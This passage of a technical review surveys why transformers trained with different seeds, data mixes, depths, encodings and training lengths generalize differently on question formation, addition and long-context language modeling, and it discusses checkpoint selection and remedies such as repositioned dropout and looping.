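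Most studies score only the first word of the question, which is the auxiliary the model moved. Guessing among "do", "does", "don't" and "doesn't" would score about 25%. A model scores 100% on the test sentences if it always follows the hierarchical rule and 0% if it always follows the linear rule. But a model can get the first word right and the rest wrong. DuSell and Cotterell note that models in earlier work typically produced the full correct question 0% of the time.

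### Which sentences lead to which rule

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained six-layer models for 300,000 steps on many versions of this data set, using 50 random seeds for each version. All the models reached 100% on new sentences of the kind they were trained on, so this score could not show any differences between them on the test sentences.

Qin and colleagues kept the questions the same and changed only the statements that the model had to copy. Some were center-embedded, meaning that a clause interrupts the main one, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Others were right-branching, with any extra clause at the end, as in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait".

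None of the 50 runs learned the hierarchical rule when there were no copied statements, or only right-branching ones, but the runs strongly favored it when all the copied statements were center-embedded. So the rule the models learned for forming questions depended on sentences they only had to copy.

Qin and colleagues attribute this to what the models must track to predict the next word, since training covered the statements as well as the answers. In a right-branching sentence, the verb comes soon after its subject, so a model can choose between "does" and "do" by looking at the nearest noun. That method fails on "The keys that the bear uses are on the table", where the nearest noun before "are" is "bear". The interrupting clause can also vary in length, so the model can't find the subject by looking back a fixed number of words. Tracking which verb belongs to the main clause is easier,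 and a model that does this already has the information the hierarchical rule needs.

The tense task is a second test of this idea. The model changes a past-tense sentence into the present, so "My zebra behind the peacock smiled" becomes "My zebra behind the peacock smiles." The correct rule makes the verb agree with its subject, and the linear rule makes it agree with the nearest noun. In training, the two nouns are always both singular or both plural, so both rules work. When the nouns differ in number, as in "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled", the linear rule gives "smile" instead of "smiles".

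Center-embedded sentences can appear in this training set without showing which rule is correct, as long as the nouns match. Qin and colleagues varied the share of these sentences from 5% to 95%. At 5%, most runs scored below chance on right-branching test sentences, which suggests that they followed the nearest noun. As the share rose to 50%, most runs came to follow the correct rule on both kinds of sentence. No training example contradicted the linear rule, so the center-embedded sentences must have made the correct rule easier to learn or more useful for predicting other words.

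In the question task, small changes in the mix had large effects. Replacing 1% of the center-embedded statements with right-branching ones made models much less likely to learn the hierarchical rule. With 99% right-branching and 1% center-embedded statements, models consistently learned the linear rule and scored 0% on the test sentences. When all the statements were right-branching, accuracy rose to about 25%, no better than guessing, because the models no longer followed either rule.

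### Runs that never settle

In many runs, accuracy on the test sentences kept swinging up and down while accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect. These runs did not settle on either rule, so stopping one a few thousand steps earlier or later could change its test score considerably.

To measure this, Qin and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps and calculated the average change in test accuracy from one checkpoint to the next. They call this the total variation:

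TV = (1/|*T*|) Σ |Acc_*t* − Acc_(*t*−1)|

Here Acc_*t* is the accuracy on the test sentences at checkpoint *t*, and the sum runs over all |*T*| checkpoints, about 150 in 300,000 steps. A run that alternates between 40% and 80% has a total variation of 40 points, and one that stays at 0% or 100% has a total variation of zero. A run that jumps once from 0% to 100% and stays there has a total variation of only about 0.7 points, because the jump is averaged over 150 checkpoints. Repeated swings therefore raise the measure much more than a single change of rule does, even a late one.

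Qin and colleagues then trained 50 seeds on each of five mixes of center-embedded and right-branching statements. In every mix, the stable runs ended at either 0% or 100%. When one type of statement dominated, stable runs usually learned the rule favored by that type. With a more even mix, more runs were unstable, and the stable ones could learn either rule.

The less stable a run was, the less consistently its final model applied either rule, so the two clusters were clear only after Qin and colleagues excluded the unstable runs. A histogram of all the final scores would mix models that had settled on a rule with models whose accuracy was still swinging when training ended. Someone who looked only at final scores might conclude that a run with 60% accuracy had partly learned the hierarchical rule, when a slightly earlier checkpoint might have scored 20% or 90%.

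### How varied the sentences are

But a stable run does not necessarily follow a general rule. Qin and colleagues found this when they varied how many sentence structures appeared among the copied statements. "My unicorn loves her rabbit" and "Your zebra eats some apples" count as one structure because they differ only in wording. Every training set had 50,000 questions and 50,000 center-embedded statements, so only the variety of structures changed.

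| Structures among the copied statements | Test accuracy during training | Usual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Stable | No general rule |
| 5 to 20 | Often oscillates | Differs between runs |
| 50 or more | Stable | Hierarchical rule |

With very few structures, the models could memorize how to handle each one. Qin and colleagues checked this by training models on statements with a single center-embedded structure. The models formed correct questions from test sentences with the same or a similar structure but did no better than guessing on very different structures, so they had learned something narrower than either rule. When models were trained on five structures, accuracy no longer depended on how similar a test sentence was to the training sentences, which suggests that the models had begun to extend the rule.

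The instability in the middle range seems to come from having too many structures to memorize easily but too few to make a general rule clearly better. Adding a little variety to training data that has very little might therefore make results less predictable before it improves them.

More variety does not always lead models to learn the correct rule. Qin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a set of statements in which 99% were right-branching, and varied the structures of the remaining 1%. The same three ranges appeared, but at high variety the models settled on the linear rule. Greater variety led the models to learn a general rule, and the share of center-embedded sentences influenced which rule they learned.

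### Eighty seeds per setting

Zhao and colleagues included the question task in their study of sudden improvements. They trained 80 seeds per setting for 600,000 steps, twice as long as Qin and colleagues, so the percentages in the two studies aren't directly comparable.

Increasing the share of center-embedded statements to 10% raised average accuracy on the test sentences from near zero to about 80%. This average combines two groups of runs, one at 0% and another between 80% and 100%, so it doesn't show how accurate a typical run was. Because no run can score above 100%, an average of about 80% means that at least about four fifths of the runs were in the higher group.

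Adding more center-embedded statements made runs more likely to learn the hierarchical rule, but the lower group never disappeared. Some runs still learned the linear rule even when every copied statement was center-embedded. Zhao and colleagues suggest that even this training set may not have been varied enough.

Zhao and colleagues also compared models of different depths, with 90% of the statements center-embedded. The scores of three-layer models formed a single cluster around 70%, and few runs reached 100%. Six-layer models split into two groups, with most at 100% and some at 0%. They conclude that the smaller models lacked the capacity to apply either rule systematically.

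Greater depth thus made individual models more consistent but increased the differences between runs. Someone who trained one model of each size would probably see an improvement from about 70% to 100%, but could see a fall to 0%. This differs from addition, where the smallest models all failed on longer sums and larger ones began to succeed.

Zhao and colleagues also found the two groups of six-layer models when they measured loss instead of accuracy, so the scoring rule alone can't explain the split. They confirmed the split with Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of scores departs from the closest distribution with a single peak.

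The design of the network can also affect which rule it learns. DuSell and Cotterell replaced one of five attention layers with a stack, a form of memory that can keep track of unfinished clauses. Averaged over five runs, the best version produced the entire correct question 32% of the time. On a variant of the tense task, however, it still tended to follow the linear rule.

### How this differs from failing on longer inputs

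In both question formation and addition, models can fit the training data perfectly in more than one way, and the seed can influence which way they find. But the question task rules out some explanations that remain possible for longer sums. The models have already copied sentences of the same type as the test sentences, so unfamiliar positions are unlikely to be the problem. Attention also doesn't have to spread over a much longer input.

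The mistakes also differ. The better addition models mostly made scattered single-digit errors, and nobody has found a simple wrong rule that accounts for them. In question formation, a score of 0% is evidence of a rule, because guessing would give about 25%. A model with that score avoids the correct auxiliary every time, and the linear rule explains how. That rule also predicts which wrong auxiliary the model will choose in a sentence it has never seen. This makes the task useful for studying whether researchers can tell in advance which rule a model has learned, as *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data? (2025)* does.

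Training data affects how models generalize on both tasks. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues made addition models generalize better by including carries of all lengths. In question formation, though, researchers can push nearly all runs toward the wrong rule, or most of them toward the right one, by changing only the sentences that the models copy. They know the competing rules, so they can work out which sentences make each rule more useful.

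This also limits what researchers can learn from comparing seeds. If two runs disagree about the test sentences, at least one has not learned the right rule, but two runs that agree can both be wrong. When 99% of the statements were right-branching and the rest were varied enough, the runs agreed with one another and consistently moved the wrong auxiliary.

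## Does longer training help or hurt?

Some of the question-forming models never settled on a rule, so their test scores depended on when training stopped. Longer training has also moved accuracy in one direction, raising it on unfamiliar sentences in some experiments and lowering it on longer texts in others, and neither change showed up in scores on familiar inputs.

### Late gains on unfamiliar sentences

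Petty and Frank (2021) and Mueller and colleagues (2022) had concluded that ordinary transformers fail on question formation and similar tasks, with accuracies below 20% on the test sentences. Both groups used early stopping, which ends training once accuracy stops improving on held-out sentences similar to the training sentences.

Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, trained every model for 300,000 steps, past the point where early stopping would have ended training. They used ten seeds at each of five depths, from 2 to 10 layers. At the best depth, average accuracy on the question test rose from under 40% at the early-stopping point to just under 90% at the end. On the tense task, it rose from under 50% to just under 80%. Several runs were almost perfect.

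They named this structural grokking. In ordinary grokking, which Power and colleagues described in 2022, a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later gets new examples of the same kind right. That change can be detected with a validation set of the same kind as the training data. In structural grokking, the model already gets new sentences of the same kind right, and its accuracy on a different kind improves later.

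Murty and colleagues found a similar late gain in models that had to close nested brackets of 20 types. The models trained for 400,000 steps and were tested on strings whose patterns of opening and closing never occurred in training.

Their curves are averages over ten seeds, so a gradual rise could come from runs that each changed quickly but at different times. They also counted a run as successful if its test accuracy ever passed 80%, even if it later fell back. Qin and colleagues later found many runs whose accuracy swung in this way. The counts may therefore be higher than the number of runs that would have the correct rule at a stopping point fixed in advance.

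### The best depth

Most seeds succeeded at an intermediate depth, but very shallow and very deep models rarely or never did. Qin and colleagues, who took their settings from this and later work, used six layers for questions and four for tense. Depth may also help explain the earlier failures, because Petty and Frank used one to three layers and some of Mueller and colleagues' models had twelve.

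Murty and colleagues looked for an internal property that distinguishes the best depth. Their tree-structure score measures how closely a tree-shaped calculation can approximate what the transformer computes. Such a calculation builds a vector for "the dogs that do wait" from those words alone, then combines it with the vectors of neighboring phrases. The score rose during training at every depth they compared and reached its highest value at the best one. Two other measures, the size of the weights and how narrowly attention focuses, also rose at every depth, but they were highest in shallow models that never learned the correct rule.

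All the models, including those that failed, came to group words much as a linguist would. The best depth differed from the others in how closely the models' calculations followed a tree. Because this comparison is between depths, it doesn't show that this measure can distinguish good seeds from bad ones at the same depth.

An intermediate depth isn't always best. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trained small networks without attention, using five seeds per depth. Four of the two-layer networks eventually grokked, as did three of the eight-layer ones, but none of the four-layer networks did within 400,000 steps. The eight-layer networks were also wider and had extra components that stabilize training, so depth was not the only difference. One two-layer network grokked only at step 212,000, so a run stopped at step 200,000 would have counted it as a failure.

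### When is there a late gain?

Early stopping would have hidden most of the improvement in Murty and colleagues' models, but it may not be the main reason the earlier models failed. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024), Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues point out that the earlier studies also used a different training objective. The earlier models learned to predict only the output, such as the question, while Murty and colleagues' models learned to predict every token, including those of the original statement.

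Ahuja and colleagues compared five training objectives on five tasks, and only one, predicting every token, consistently led models to learn the hierarchical rule. More training might therefore not have helped the earlier models. Zhou, Alon and colleagues found a similar pattern in preliminary experiments on addition with index hints. Models trained to predict every token could extrapolate to longer sums, while models that read the whole problem in both directions and predicted only the answer consistently had trouble with them.

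Ahuja and colleagues also removed selected attention heads from a trained model and found two smaller networks inside it, one that followed the linear rule and one that followed the hierarchical rule. Both persisted throughout training, even when the full model mostly followed one of them. A late change in the model's behavior may therefore require only a shift in the balance between two rules it already contains. The two networks did not coexist when the training data included examples that only the hierarchical rule fits.

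Qin and colleagues argue that structural grokking happens when some of the training sentences favor one rule and some favor the other. If nearly all of them favor the same rule, the model learns that rule early, and there is no late transition. Even on mixed data, longer training doesn't guarantee that the model learns the right rule. Some of Zhao and colleagues' runs still followed the linear rule after 600,000 steps.

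Longer training on ordinary text can also help a model with tasks it learns later. *Extrapolation by Association* took checkpoints of SmolLM-360M, a small language model, from between step 160,000 and step 2.56 million of its original training, and fine-tuned each on reversed addition or on finding paths through mazes. The model scored close to zero on addition before fine-tuning. Afterwards, later checkpoints did better on problems longer than those they had been fine-tuned on.

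### Accuracy on long sums during training

The ten addition runs scored perfectly at the trained lengths by step 10,000 of 50,000. To see how the remaining steps affected longer sums, Zhou, Alon and colleagues compared accuracy at 30 digits, which is within the training range, with accuracy at 90 digits (70 for RoPE).

Accuracy on 30-digit sums soon levelled off near 100%, but accuracy on longer sums kept changing, in ways that depended on the position encoding. With FIRE, it generally rose through training, although individual runs fluctuated between checkpoints. With the other encodings, it was more erratic. In some cases it stayed low for a long time and then rose sharply, while accuracy on 30-digit sums didn't change.

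Exact match exaggerates these swings but can't explain them. If the error rate per digit had changed at all lengths, accuracy at 30 digits would have changed too. It hardly moved, so the models must have become better or worse at long sums in particular.

With FIRE, more training was usually better, at least up to 50,000 steps. But the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the weights, also fell to a tenth of its peak over the run, so these curves can't separate the effect of more training from that of smaller steps.

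### Losing the ability to handle longer texts

In language models, longer training can do harm. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with 400 million weights on 40 billion tokens of text, in stretches of about 2,000 tokens. They tested the models on longer texts by measuring the loss at each position in long scientific papers and by running RULER, a benchmark for finding and using information in long inputs, at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens.

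With weight decay, both measures were best at around 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then got worse. Without weight decay, the model peaked at 44,000 steps, with a RULER score 55% higher than the best score with weight decay. Its score then fell too, to almost half its maximum by the end of training at about 80,000 steps. The learning rate was constant from soon after the start until roughly the last fifth of training, so both declines began while it was constant.

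These curves show the best of three seeds in each setting, chosen by RULER score on longer texts. That makes the decline more convincing, since even the best run with weight decay lost its ability to extrapolate. By the end of training, a model with weight decay scored 40% on RULER at the trained length and 3% at twice that length.

Vasylenko and colleagues call this length overfitting, because the model adapts too closely to the length of its training texts. They were following up a result on recurrent networks by Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*. Their 85-million-weight model, trained on stretches of 1,024 tokens, handled longer texts at first and began to fail on them only after about 13 billion tokens of training, 7.5 times the common rule-of-thumb amount for its size.

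A recurrent network's stored state starts at zero for each training text. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu suggest that the network becomes too specialized in the states it reaches within 1,024 tokens, so it handles the unfamiliar states of longer texts badly. To test this, they continued training models but started each text from the final state of a different text. After only 500 steps of this training, models trained on 2,000-token texts could handle 128,000 tokens. A transformer doesn't carry a single state forward, so the explanation can't apply to it directly, but it too may adapt to conditions that occur only in short texts.

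### Where dropout goes

Dropout is a common way to reduce overfitting. At each training step, it sets a random fraction *p* of the numbers in a vector to zero and divides the rest by 1 − *p*, which keeps the average unchanged. After training, the model uses all the numbers as they are.

Vasylenko and colleagues argue that dropout usually sits in the wrong place for length generalization. Transformers normally apply it to the output of an attention or feed-forward step, just before a normalization that divides the vector by its typical size. With *p* = 0.2, the surviving numbers are 25% larger, so their squares are about 56% larger. Only 80% of them survive, so the average square rises by 25%. The normalization then divides by too large a number, and the next layer receives a weaker average signal in training than it will in use. The average signal in training is smaller by a factor of

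1/√(1 + κ*p*/(1 − *p*)),

where κ compares the average square of the part that dropout affects with that of the whole vector. If κ is 0.5 and *p* is 0.2, the signal is about 6% weaker in training.

Applying dropout after the normalization removes this mismatch in the average, but the signal still varies more in training than in use. Variance-preserving affine dropout (VPAD) rescales and shifts the numbers to reduce that difference too.

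In the 400-million-weight models, VPAD slowed the decline considerably. After 12,000 steps, the model with VPAD scored higher on longer RULER inputs than the models without dropout did at any point, and at 44,000 steps it was 60% ahead of the model without weight decay. At twice the trained length, a model with VPAD scored 35%, while the one with weight decay scored 3%. Conventionally placed dropout did worse than no dropout on the loss and a simple search task, two of the three tests.

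When Vasylenko and colleagues continued training SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, on texts of about 4,000 tokens, strong dropout after the normalization improved its results on longer texts but worsened them at the trained length. They first limited most of its attention layers to the latest 4,000 tokens. The resulting model could not find a hidden fact in 8,000 tokens of text. With the dropout, it found the fact every time in texts of up to 256,000 tokens. On the broader RULER tests, its score rose from 0.5% to 51% at 8,000 tokens but fell from 83% to 74% at 4,000. VPAD made that drop smaller, with scores of 78% at 4,000 tokens and 54% at 8,000.

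The results on addition seem to contradict all this. Zhou, Alon and colleagues found that a dropout rate of 0.2 severely hurt accuracy on 100-digit sums, and that moderate weight decay slightly improved the chance of a good run. Vasylenko and colleagues attribute the dropout result to where the dropout was placed. That explanation is plausible, but they did not test addition.

Their nearest equivalent trains a recurrent network to copy strings of 50 to 100 tokens, with five seeds per setting. At 150 tokens, average exact-match accuracy was 33% with weight decay, 43% without it and 69% with VPAD, with standard deviations across seeds of between 14 and 22 points. VPAD's advantage over no dropout is about three standard errors, so it is probably real. The apparent harm from weight decay is less than one standard error and could easily be chance.

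### Generalizing first and memorizing later

In-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its input, shows a different kind of decline. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) studied it in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* by training models to predict the next ball in a sequence. The balls in each sequence are drawn from one of *D* urns, each with its own mixture of colors.

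One way to predict is to remember all *D* urns and work out which one the balls probably came from. Another is to estimate the mixture from the colors seen so far, without assuming that the urn is familiar. The first method predicts better for the training urns, but only the second works well for a new urn.

When trained on few urns, the models memorized them. Models trained on an intermediate number first behaved like the general method and later switched to memorizing, so their predictions for new urns got worse as training continued. This pattern is called transient generalization, and Wurgaft and colleagues also found it in two other tasks, fitting lines and classifying items.

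They explain it as a trade-off between fit and complexity. Early in training, a simpler solution has the advantage. As training continues, evidence builds up in favor of the solution that predicts the training data better. After *N* training steps, the log odds of memorizing over generalizing are

*γN*^(1−*α*) Δ*L* − Δ*K*.

Here Δ*L* is how much lower the loss is with memorizing, and Δ*K* is the extra penalty for its complexity. The constants *γ* and *α* describe how fast evidence builds up. The switch comes when the two terms are equal, which gives

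*N** = (Δ*K* / (*γ*Δ*L*))^(1/(1−*α*)).

More urns take more information to remember, so Δ*K* grows. They also cover the possible mixtures more densely, so remembering them helps less and Δ*L* shrinks. Both changes delay the switch. If *α* were 0.5, doubling Δ*K* alone would make the switch come four times as late. With enough different urns, the switch might not come within any realistic amount of training.

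With three fitted constants per task, this model closely matched how transformers moved between the two methods, with correlations of 0.98 or 0.99. It also accounts for wider networks memorizing more, if their complexity penalty is smaller. But Wurgaft and colleagues fitted it to predictions on sequences like those in training, in tasks with only two plausible methods. They name extending it to unfamiliar inputs as a next step.

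The same reasoning may explain why longer training helps with some tasks and hurts with others. If further training favors whichever solution fits the training data better, it should help when that solution is the general rule. That may be the case in question formation, where following the structure of a center-embedded sentence helps the model predict its next word. With a moderate number of urns, the narrower solution fits better, so further training hurts. On addition problems, a correct procedure and one that fails beyond 40 digits can fit the training sums equally well. The data then do little to favor either procedure, which is consistent with the wandering curves. This explanation goes well beyond what the urn experiments tested.

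### Sums and texts measure different things

The addition results and the language-model results aren't directly comparable. A model must use every digit to add two 90-digit numbers correctly, but it could predict the next word of a long paper reasonably well from only the last 2,000 tokens, as it did in training. If its loss rises sharply beyond that length, the earlier text must be interfering with its use of the recent text. So a model's loss on long texts doesn't show whether it has learned a general procedure. RULER is closer to the algorithmic tasks because its questions have definite answers, but it covers many skills at once.

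The amount of training isn't comparable either. The addition models processed about 13 billion tokens in 50,000 steps, or more than 500 tokens per weight. The language models with weight decay performed best after roughly 15 to 37 tokens per weight. *Forgetting Transformer* (2025) also found that a language model's loss beyond its training length was sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. A stopping point that works well for one training recipe may therefore work badly for another.

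### Which checkpoint to keep

Researchers commonly keep the checkpoint that scores best on held-out examples similar to the training data. When every checkpoint after the first fifth of a run scores 100%, as with addition, this rule can't distinguish between them. If ties go to the earliest checkpoint, the rule misses any later gain, as early stopping did in question formation. In language modeling, the loss at the trained length usually keeps falling, so the rule tends to select a late checkpoint, when the model may no longer be able to handle longer texts. The rule would also reject the SmolLM3 models with strong dropout, which lost 6 to 9 points at the trained length but gained more than 50 at twice that length.

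Averaging the weights of several checkpoints avoids having to choose one. When Vasylenko and colleagues averaged ten checkpoints of SmolLM3, its success rate at finding a hidden fact in 8,000 tokens rose from 0% to 41%, with no loss at 4,000. Averaging thirty raised it to 68%, but the success rate at 4,000 tokens fell from 100% to 80%.

A more direct solution is to choose a checkpoint using a small set of longer examples. Suppose someone trains a model on sums of up to 40 digits, saves 25 checkpoints and tests each on 200 sums of 60 digits. At an accuracy near 50%, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, which is small enough to identify a checkpoint that is much better than the others. However, the highest score will overstate that checkpoint's accuracy. If all 25 checkpoints were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score would be about 7 points too high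 on average. Estimating the chosen checkpoint's accuracy without this bias requires testing it on new sums, and a claim about 100 digits requires testing on sums of 100 digits.

Because we used the 60-digit sums to choose the checkpoint, they no longer test it on a length that played no part in the choice, and it may still fail at 80 digits. But their influence is small. Choosing one of 25 checkpoints uses less than five bits of information, far too little for the model to memorize the answers. The choice can therefore favor a checkpoint that handles longer sums in general, but only if the run produced one.

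Someone who has correct long examples could train on them instead of using them to compare checkpoints. This is easy for addition, because a program can generate any number of correct 60-digit sums, but it would still be unclear how the model performs beyond 60 digits. For long documents whose answers people have to check by hand, there may be only a few hundred examples, which is enough to compare checkpoints but perhaps too few to improve the model much through training.

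## What makes success on longer inputs more dependable?

Choosing among checkpoints helps only if one of them can handle longer inputs. Other remedies change the positions, the data or the network so that more runs produce such a model. A remedy that lets the best or average run handle longer inputs doesn't necessarily make runs differ less, or vice versa. Many studies measure only how long an input the best or average run can handle.

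### Encodings and formats depend on each other

Zhou, Alon and colleagues tested four position encodings with several data formats. When they removed the index hints, every encoding failed on sums longer than those in training. With FIRE or with no encoding, the models did badly with every seed even on 40-digit sums, a length included in their training. A favorable seed therefore could not make up for missing index hints.

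Other changes helped some encodings and hurt others. Randomized positions greatly improved FIRE but made KerpleLog much worse. Random spaces between the digits, meant to stop a model from relying on exact positions, slightly helped RoPE and KerpleLog but badly hurt FIRE and the models without an encoding.

Training on longer sums had a large effect with FIRE. The best of five models trained on up to 10 digits did not extrapolate. The best model reached 25 digits when trained on up to 20, 45 when trained on up to 30, and 100 when trained on up to 40. The main comparisons of encodings and index hints likewise show the best of ten runs, so they measure how far a model can extrapolate. An appendix plots every run, and the runs still differ widely with each of the four encodings.

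### Numbering digits by place value

Index hints mark which digits belong together, but they double the length of the input. This can increase training time and memory up to fourfold, and the model has to predict the hints as well as the digits. Two groups put the same information into the position encoding instead.

In *Position Coupling*, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) give digits with the same place value the same position number. In 653 + 49 = 702, the ones digits 3, 9 and 2 might all get position 8, and the tens digits 5, 4 and 0 position 7. The starting number is random in each training example, so short sums eventually train all the positions that long sums need. In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) introduce a similar method, Abacus embeddings. They write each number's digits in reverse and count positions from the first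 digit, adding a random offset of up to 100.

Both methods work on much longer inputs than the earlier recipe. Cho and colleagues trained one-layer models on sums of up to 30 digits, and median accuracy over eight runs stayed above 95% up to 200 digits. Training on up to 10 digits was enough for sums of 70 digits. Random starting positions without the shared numbering did not work well, so training every position is not enough if the model still has to learn which digits to match.

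A median over eight runs is better evidence of dependability than a maximum over ten, but the median could stay above 95% even if three of the eight runs failed completely. Checkpoint selection also matters, because Cho and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on 200-digit sums, which requires having the correct answers to sums far longer than those in training.

McLeish and colleagues reported the average of three runs because they found their results fairly consistent. After training on up to 20 digits, a standard transformer with Abacus embeddings averaged 92.9% on longer sums of up to 100 digits. Each run must therefore have scored at least 78.7%, whereas the ten addition runs ranged from about 0% to 98%. But three runs can easily miss occasional failures. If one run in five failed, all three would still succeed about half the time.

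These encodings probably make runs agree more because they remove the hardest step to learn, finding the matching digits. They don't make training better at choosing a general procedure over a shortcut. They also require knowing in advance which tokens belong together, which is easy for addition but not for ordinary text.

Random float sampling doesn't need such knowledge. During training, Shimizu and colleagues draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each token, sort the numbers and multiply them by 1,000 to get the positions. At test time, they space the positions evenly over the same range, so the positions in a longer input are just closer together. They trained models to copy sequences of up to 20 items. With sinusoidal position vectors, the models got about 80% right at length 40, while models with no position encoding got about 20% right at length 30.

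Positions have to be distributed the same way in training and testing. When Shimizu and colleagues drew the training positions from a bell curve but kept the test positions evenly spaced, accuracy on longer inputs fell to zero. It returned to 82% when they spaced the test positions to match the bell curve.

The reported results are average accuracies over three seeds with no measure of spread, so they show how far the models generalize to longer inputs but not how much the runs differ. Accuracy still declined as inputs got longer. On addition, compressing the positions of a long input into the trained range worked slightly better.

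### Larger models and stronger regularization

Larger models did not noticeably reduce the differences between runs when Zhou, Alon and colleagues compared FIRE models with 2, 5, 25 and 268 million weights. The best of five 5-million-weight models got 80% of 100-digit sums right, more than the best of the largest models. The smallest models did worse on long sums when trained on up to 40 digits, but they did better than the 5- and 25-million-weight models when trained on up to 10.

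This seems to conflict with the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, in which larger addition models succeeded more often. But their models used RoPE, and Zhou, Alon and colleagues also found that a larger model did better with RoPE and KerpleLog, though worse with FIRE and with no positional encoding. The benefit of size may depend on the encoding. Zhao and colleagues also tested sums only five digits longer than those in training.

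Regularization, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely, helped only a little. The best weight decay values were 0.1 and 0.3, yet some runs reached about 80% at 100 digits with almost no weight decay, and others with a value of 1.0. A dropout rate of 0.1 made no significant difference, and nobody appears to have tried repositioned dropout on these sums. Even with the best of these settings, the initial weights and data order strongly affected the results.

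### Longer examples of a related task

A model can improve on longer sums by training on longer sums or on longer examples of a related task. *Extrapolation by Association* trained models on full addition up to 16 digits and on two easier tasks up to 32 digits. In one, the model adds each pair of digits without carrying, so 58 + 67 gives 15. In the other, it only marks where carries occur, which is in both places for 58 + 67. Together, the two easier tasks contain all the steps of a 32-digit sum.

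Models that trained only on addition failed soon after 16 digits. With the easier tasks added, the best runs handled sums almost as long as the longest examples of those tasks. Longer subtraction problems also helped with addition. Mazes showed the same effect. Models trained to trace a search through 32-node mazes did better on larger ones when they also trained on finding the shortest path in 64-node mazes. Swapping the two tasks also worked.

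In a control experiment, the second task looked like addition but required the model only to copy the first number. Addition did not improve, so seeing longer inputs does not alone explain the benefit. The no-carry task by itself helped more than the carry task by itself, and using both helped most. Transfer was strongest when the training lengths of the main and related tasks were within a factor of two of each other. With a larger difference, the model may learn to use length as one way to tell the tasks apart.

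Some of the five seeds still failed, possibly because no training example requires the model to use the same procedure for both tasks. A model could learn long no-carry addition with one set of attention heads and short full addition with another, without raising its training loss. Transfer improved at checkpoints where the tasks shared more heads, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

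The method therefore helps some runs succeed on longer inputs, up to about the length of the related examples, but it doesn't make success dependable. It also worked better with RoPE than with no position encoding, although models trained on a single task have often done better without one. Training on other tasks first, which steered Li and colleagues' models toward one algorithm, might help more seeds succeed, but only if those tasks favor an algorithm that extrapolates.

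### Writing out the steps

When models wrote out a running tally, all 20 parity runs succeeded once the training strings were long enough. Writing out intermediate steps can therefore help models handle longer inputs and make results more consistent between runs. But it also makes the output longer, and the model has to handle that extra length too.

Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, tested this trade-off on statements in propositional logic. They fine-tuned language models to decide whether a statement was true, training them on statements with short proofs and testing them on statements with longer ones. Some models learned to write a proof before answering, and the others learned to answer directly.

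Proofs usually helped on two broad groups of problems, in which statements of the same size could take many different forms. Direct answers did better on two narrower groups. One of these required especially long proofs and used variants of the pigeonhole principle, which holds that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole. On these problems, models with 7 billion weights did up to 50 percentage points better when they answered directly.

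Writing proofs generally led models to give fewer wrong answers, but on the harder groups it often kept them from finishing. Tong and colleagues also found that a correct final answer did not always follow from a valid proof.

Tong and colleagues found a similar trade-off in one-layer transformers that had to decide whether one symbol leads to another along a chain. As the number of separate chains grew, accuracy at untrained distances fell for models that answered directly but stayed high for models that listed the chain first. Longer chains favored direct answers. Doubling the network's width let a direct model learn chains twice as long, but a model that listed the chain could learn chains only about 1.4 times as long. They attribute the smaller gain to the longer list, which spreads the signal for the right answer over many tokens.

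The plots for the logic problems show ten runs per setting, which gives some idea of the spread. But each model was tested on only 100 statements. Near 50% accuracy, each score has a standard error of 5 points, so the scores would vary noticeably even if all ten models were equally good. This sampling error is too small to explain a 50-point gap, but it makes small differences in spread hard to interpret.

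### Repeating the same computation

A network can also take more steps without outputting each one. A looped transformer sends its vectors through the same layers several times, so it uses the same weights at each step. When McLeish and colleagues combined Abacus embeddings with looping and fed the original input back in at each layer, average accuracy on longer sums rose from 92.9% to 99.1%. If three runs average 99.1%, none can be below 97.3%, so the higher average also limits how much the runs can differ.

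Extra loops can help even when a model doesn't need them to score well in training. In *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained looped transformers to jump through a sequence of symbols. The model starts at the last symbol, finds the most recent earlier copy of it, and moves to the position just after that copy. After four such jumps, it outputs the symbol it has reached. The models were trained only on problems where the visited positions added up to an even number, then tested out of distribution on problems where the total was odd.

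Averaged over eight seeds, in-distribution accuracy was close to 100% with about two loops, while out-of-distribution accuracy kept rising until about 44 loops. Someone who chose the number of loops by in-distribution accuracy would have stopped at two and missed most of the improvement.

A toy problem shows how repetition can rule out wrong solutions. Suppose a model must learn to add 1 to the numbers 0 to 4, with 4 going back to 0, but its training examples leave out 4. If the model can learn any function, it can send 4 to any number and still fit the examples. Now suppose it must get each answer by applying one function six times in a row. Adding 1 works, because six steps take each number once around the circle and one step further. But if 4 went to 1 instead of 0, the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 would form a loop of four, and no function on these five numbers produces such a loop when applied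 six times. The other wrong answers for 4 are impossible too, so only the correct one fits.

More repetition isn't always better in this example, because a wrong answer fits again with seven applications. Xue and colleagues proved that, for suitable circle sizes, most large numbers of repetitions leave only the correct solution.

Their second explanation applies when shortcuts remain possible. The repeated part of the network may need many steps before it can express the general solution, while a shortcut works at once. With enough steps, a penalty that is larger for the shortcut can make training favor the general solution. The extra steps may not help if the penalty on the shortcut is small.

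Xue and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained a 1.5-billion-weight language model to solve polynomial equations. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, and varied how many tokens the model could write during training. Accuracy on new equations peaked at a limit of 256 tokens, but accuracy on a different kind of arithmetic problem kept improving as the limit rose to 4,096. The results held even when every model could write 4,096 tokens at test time, so the training limit had changed what the models learned. Models trained with small limits eventually gave answers with little written reasoning.

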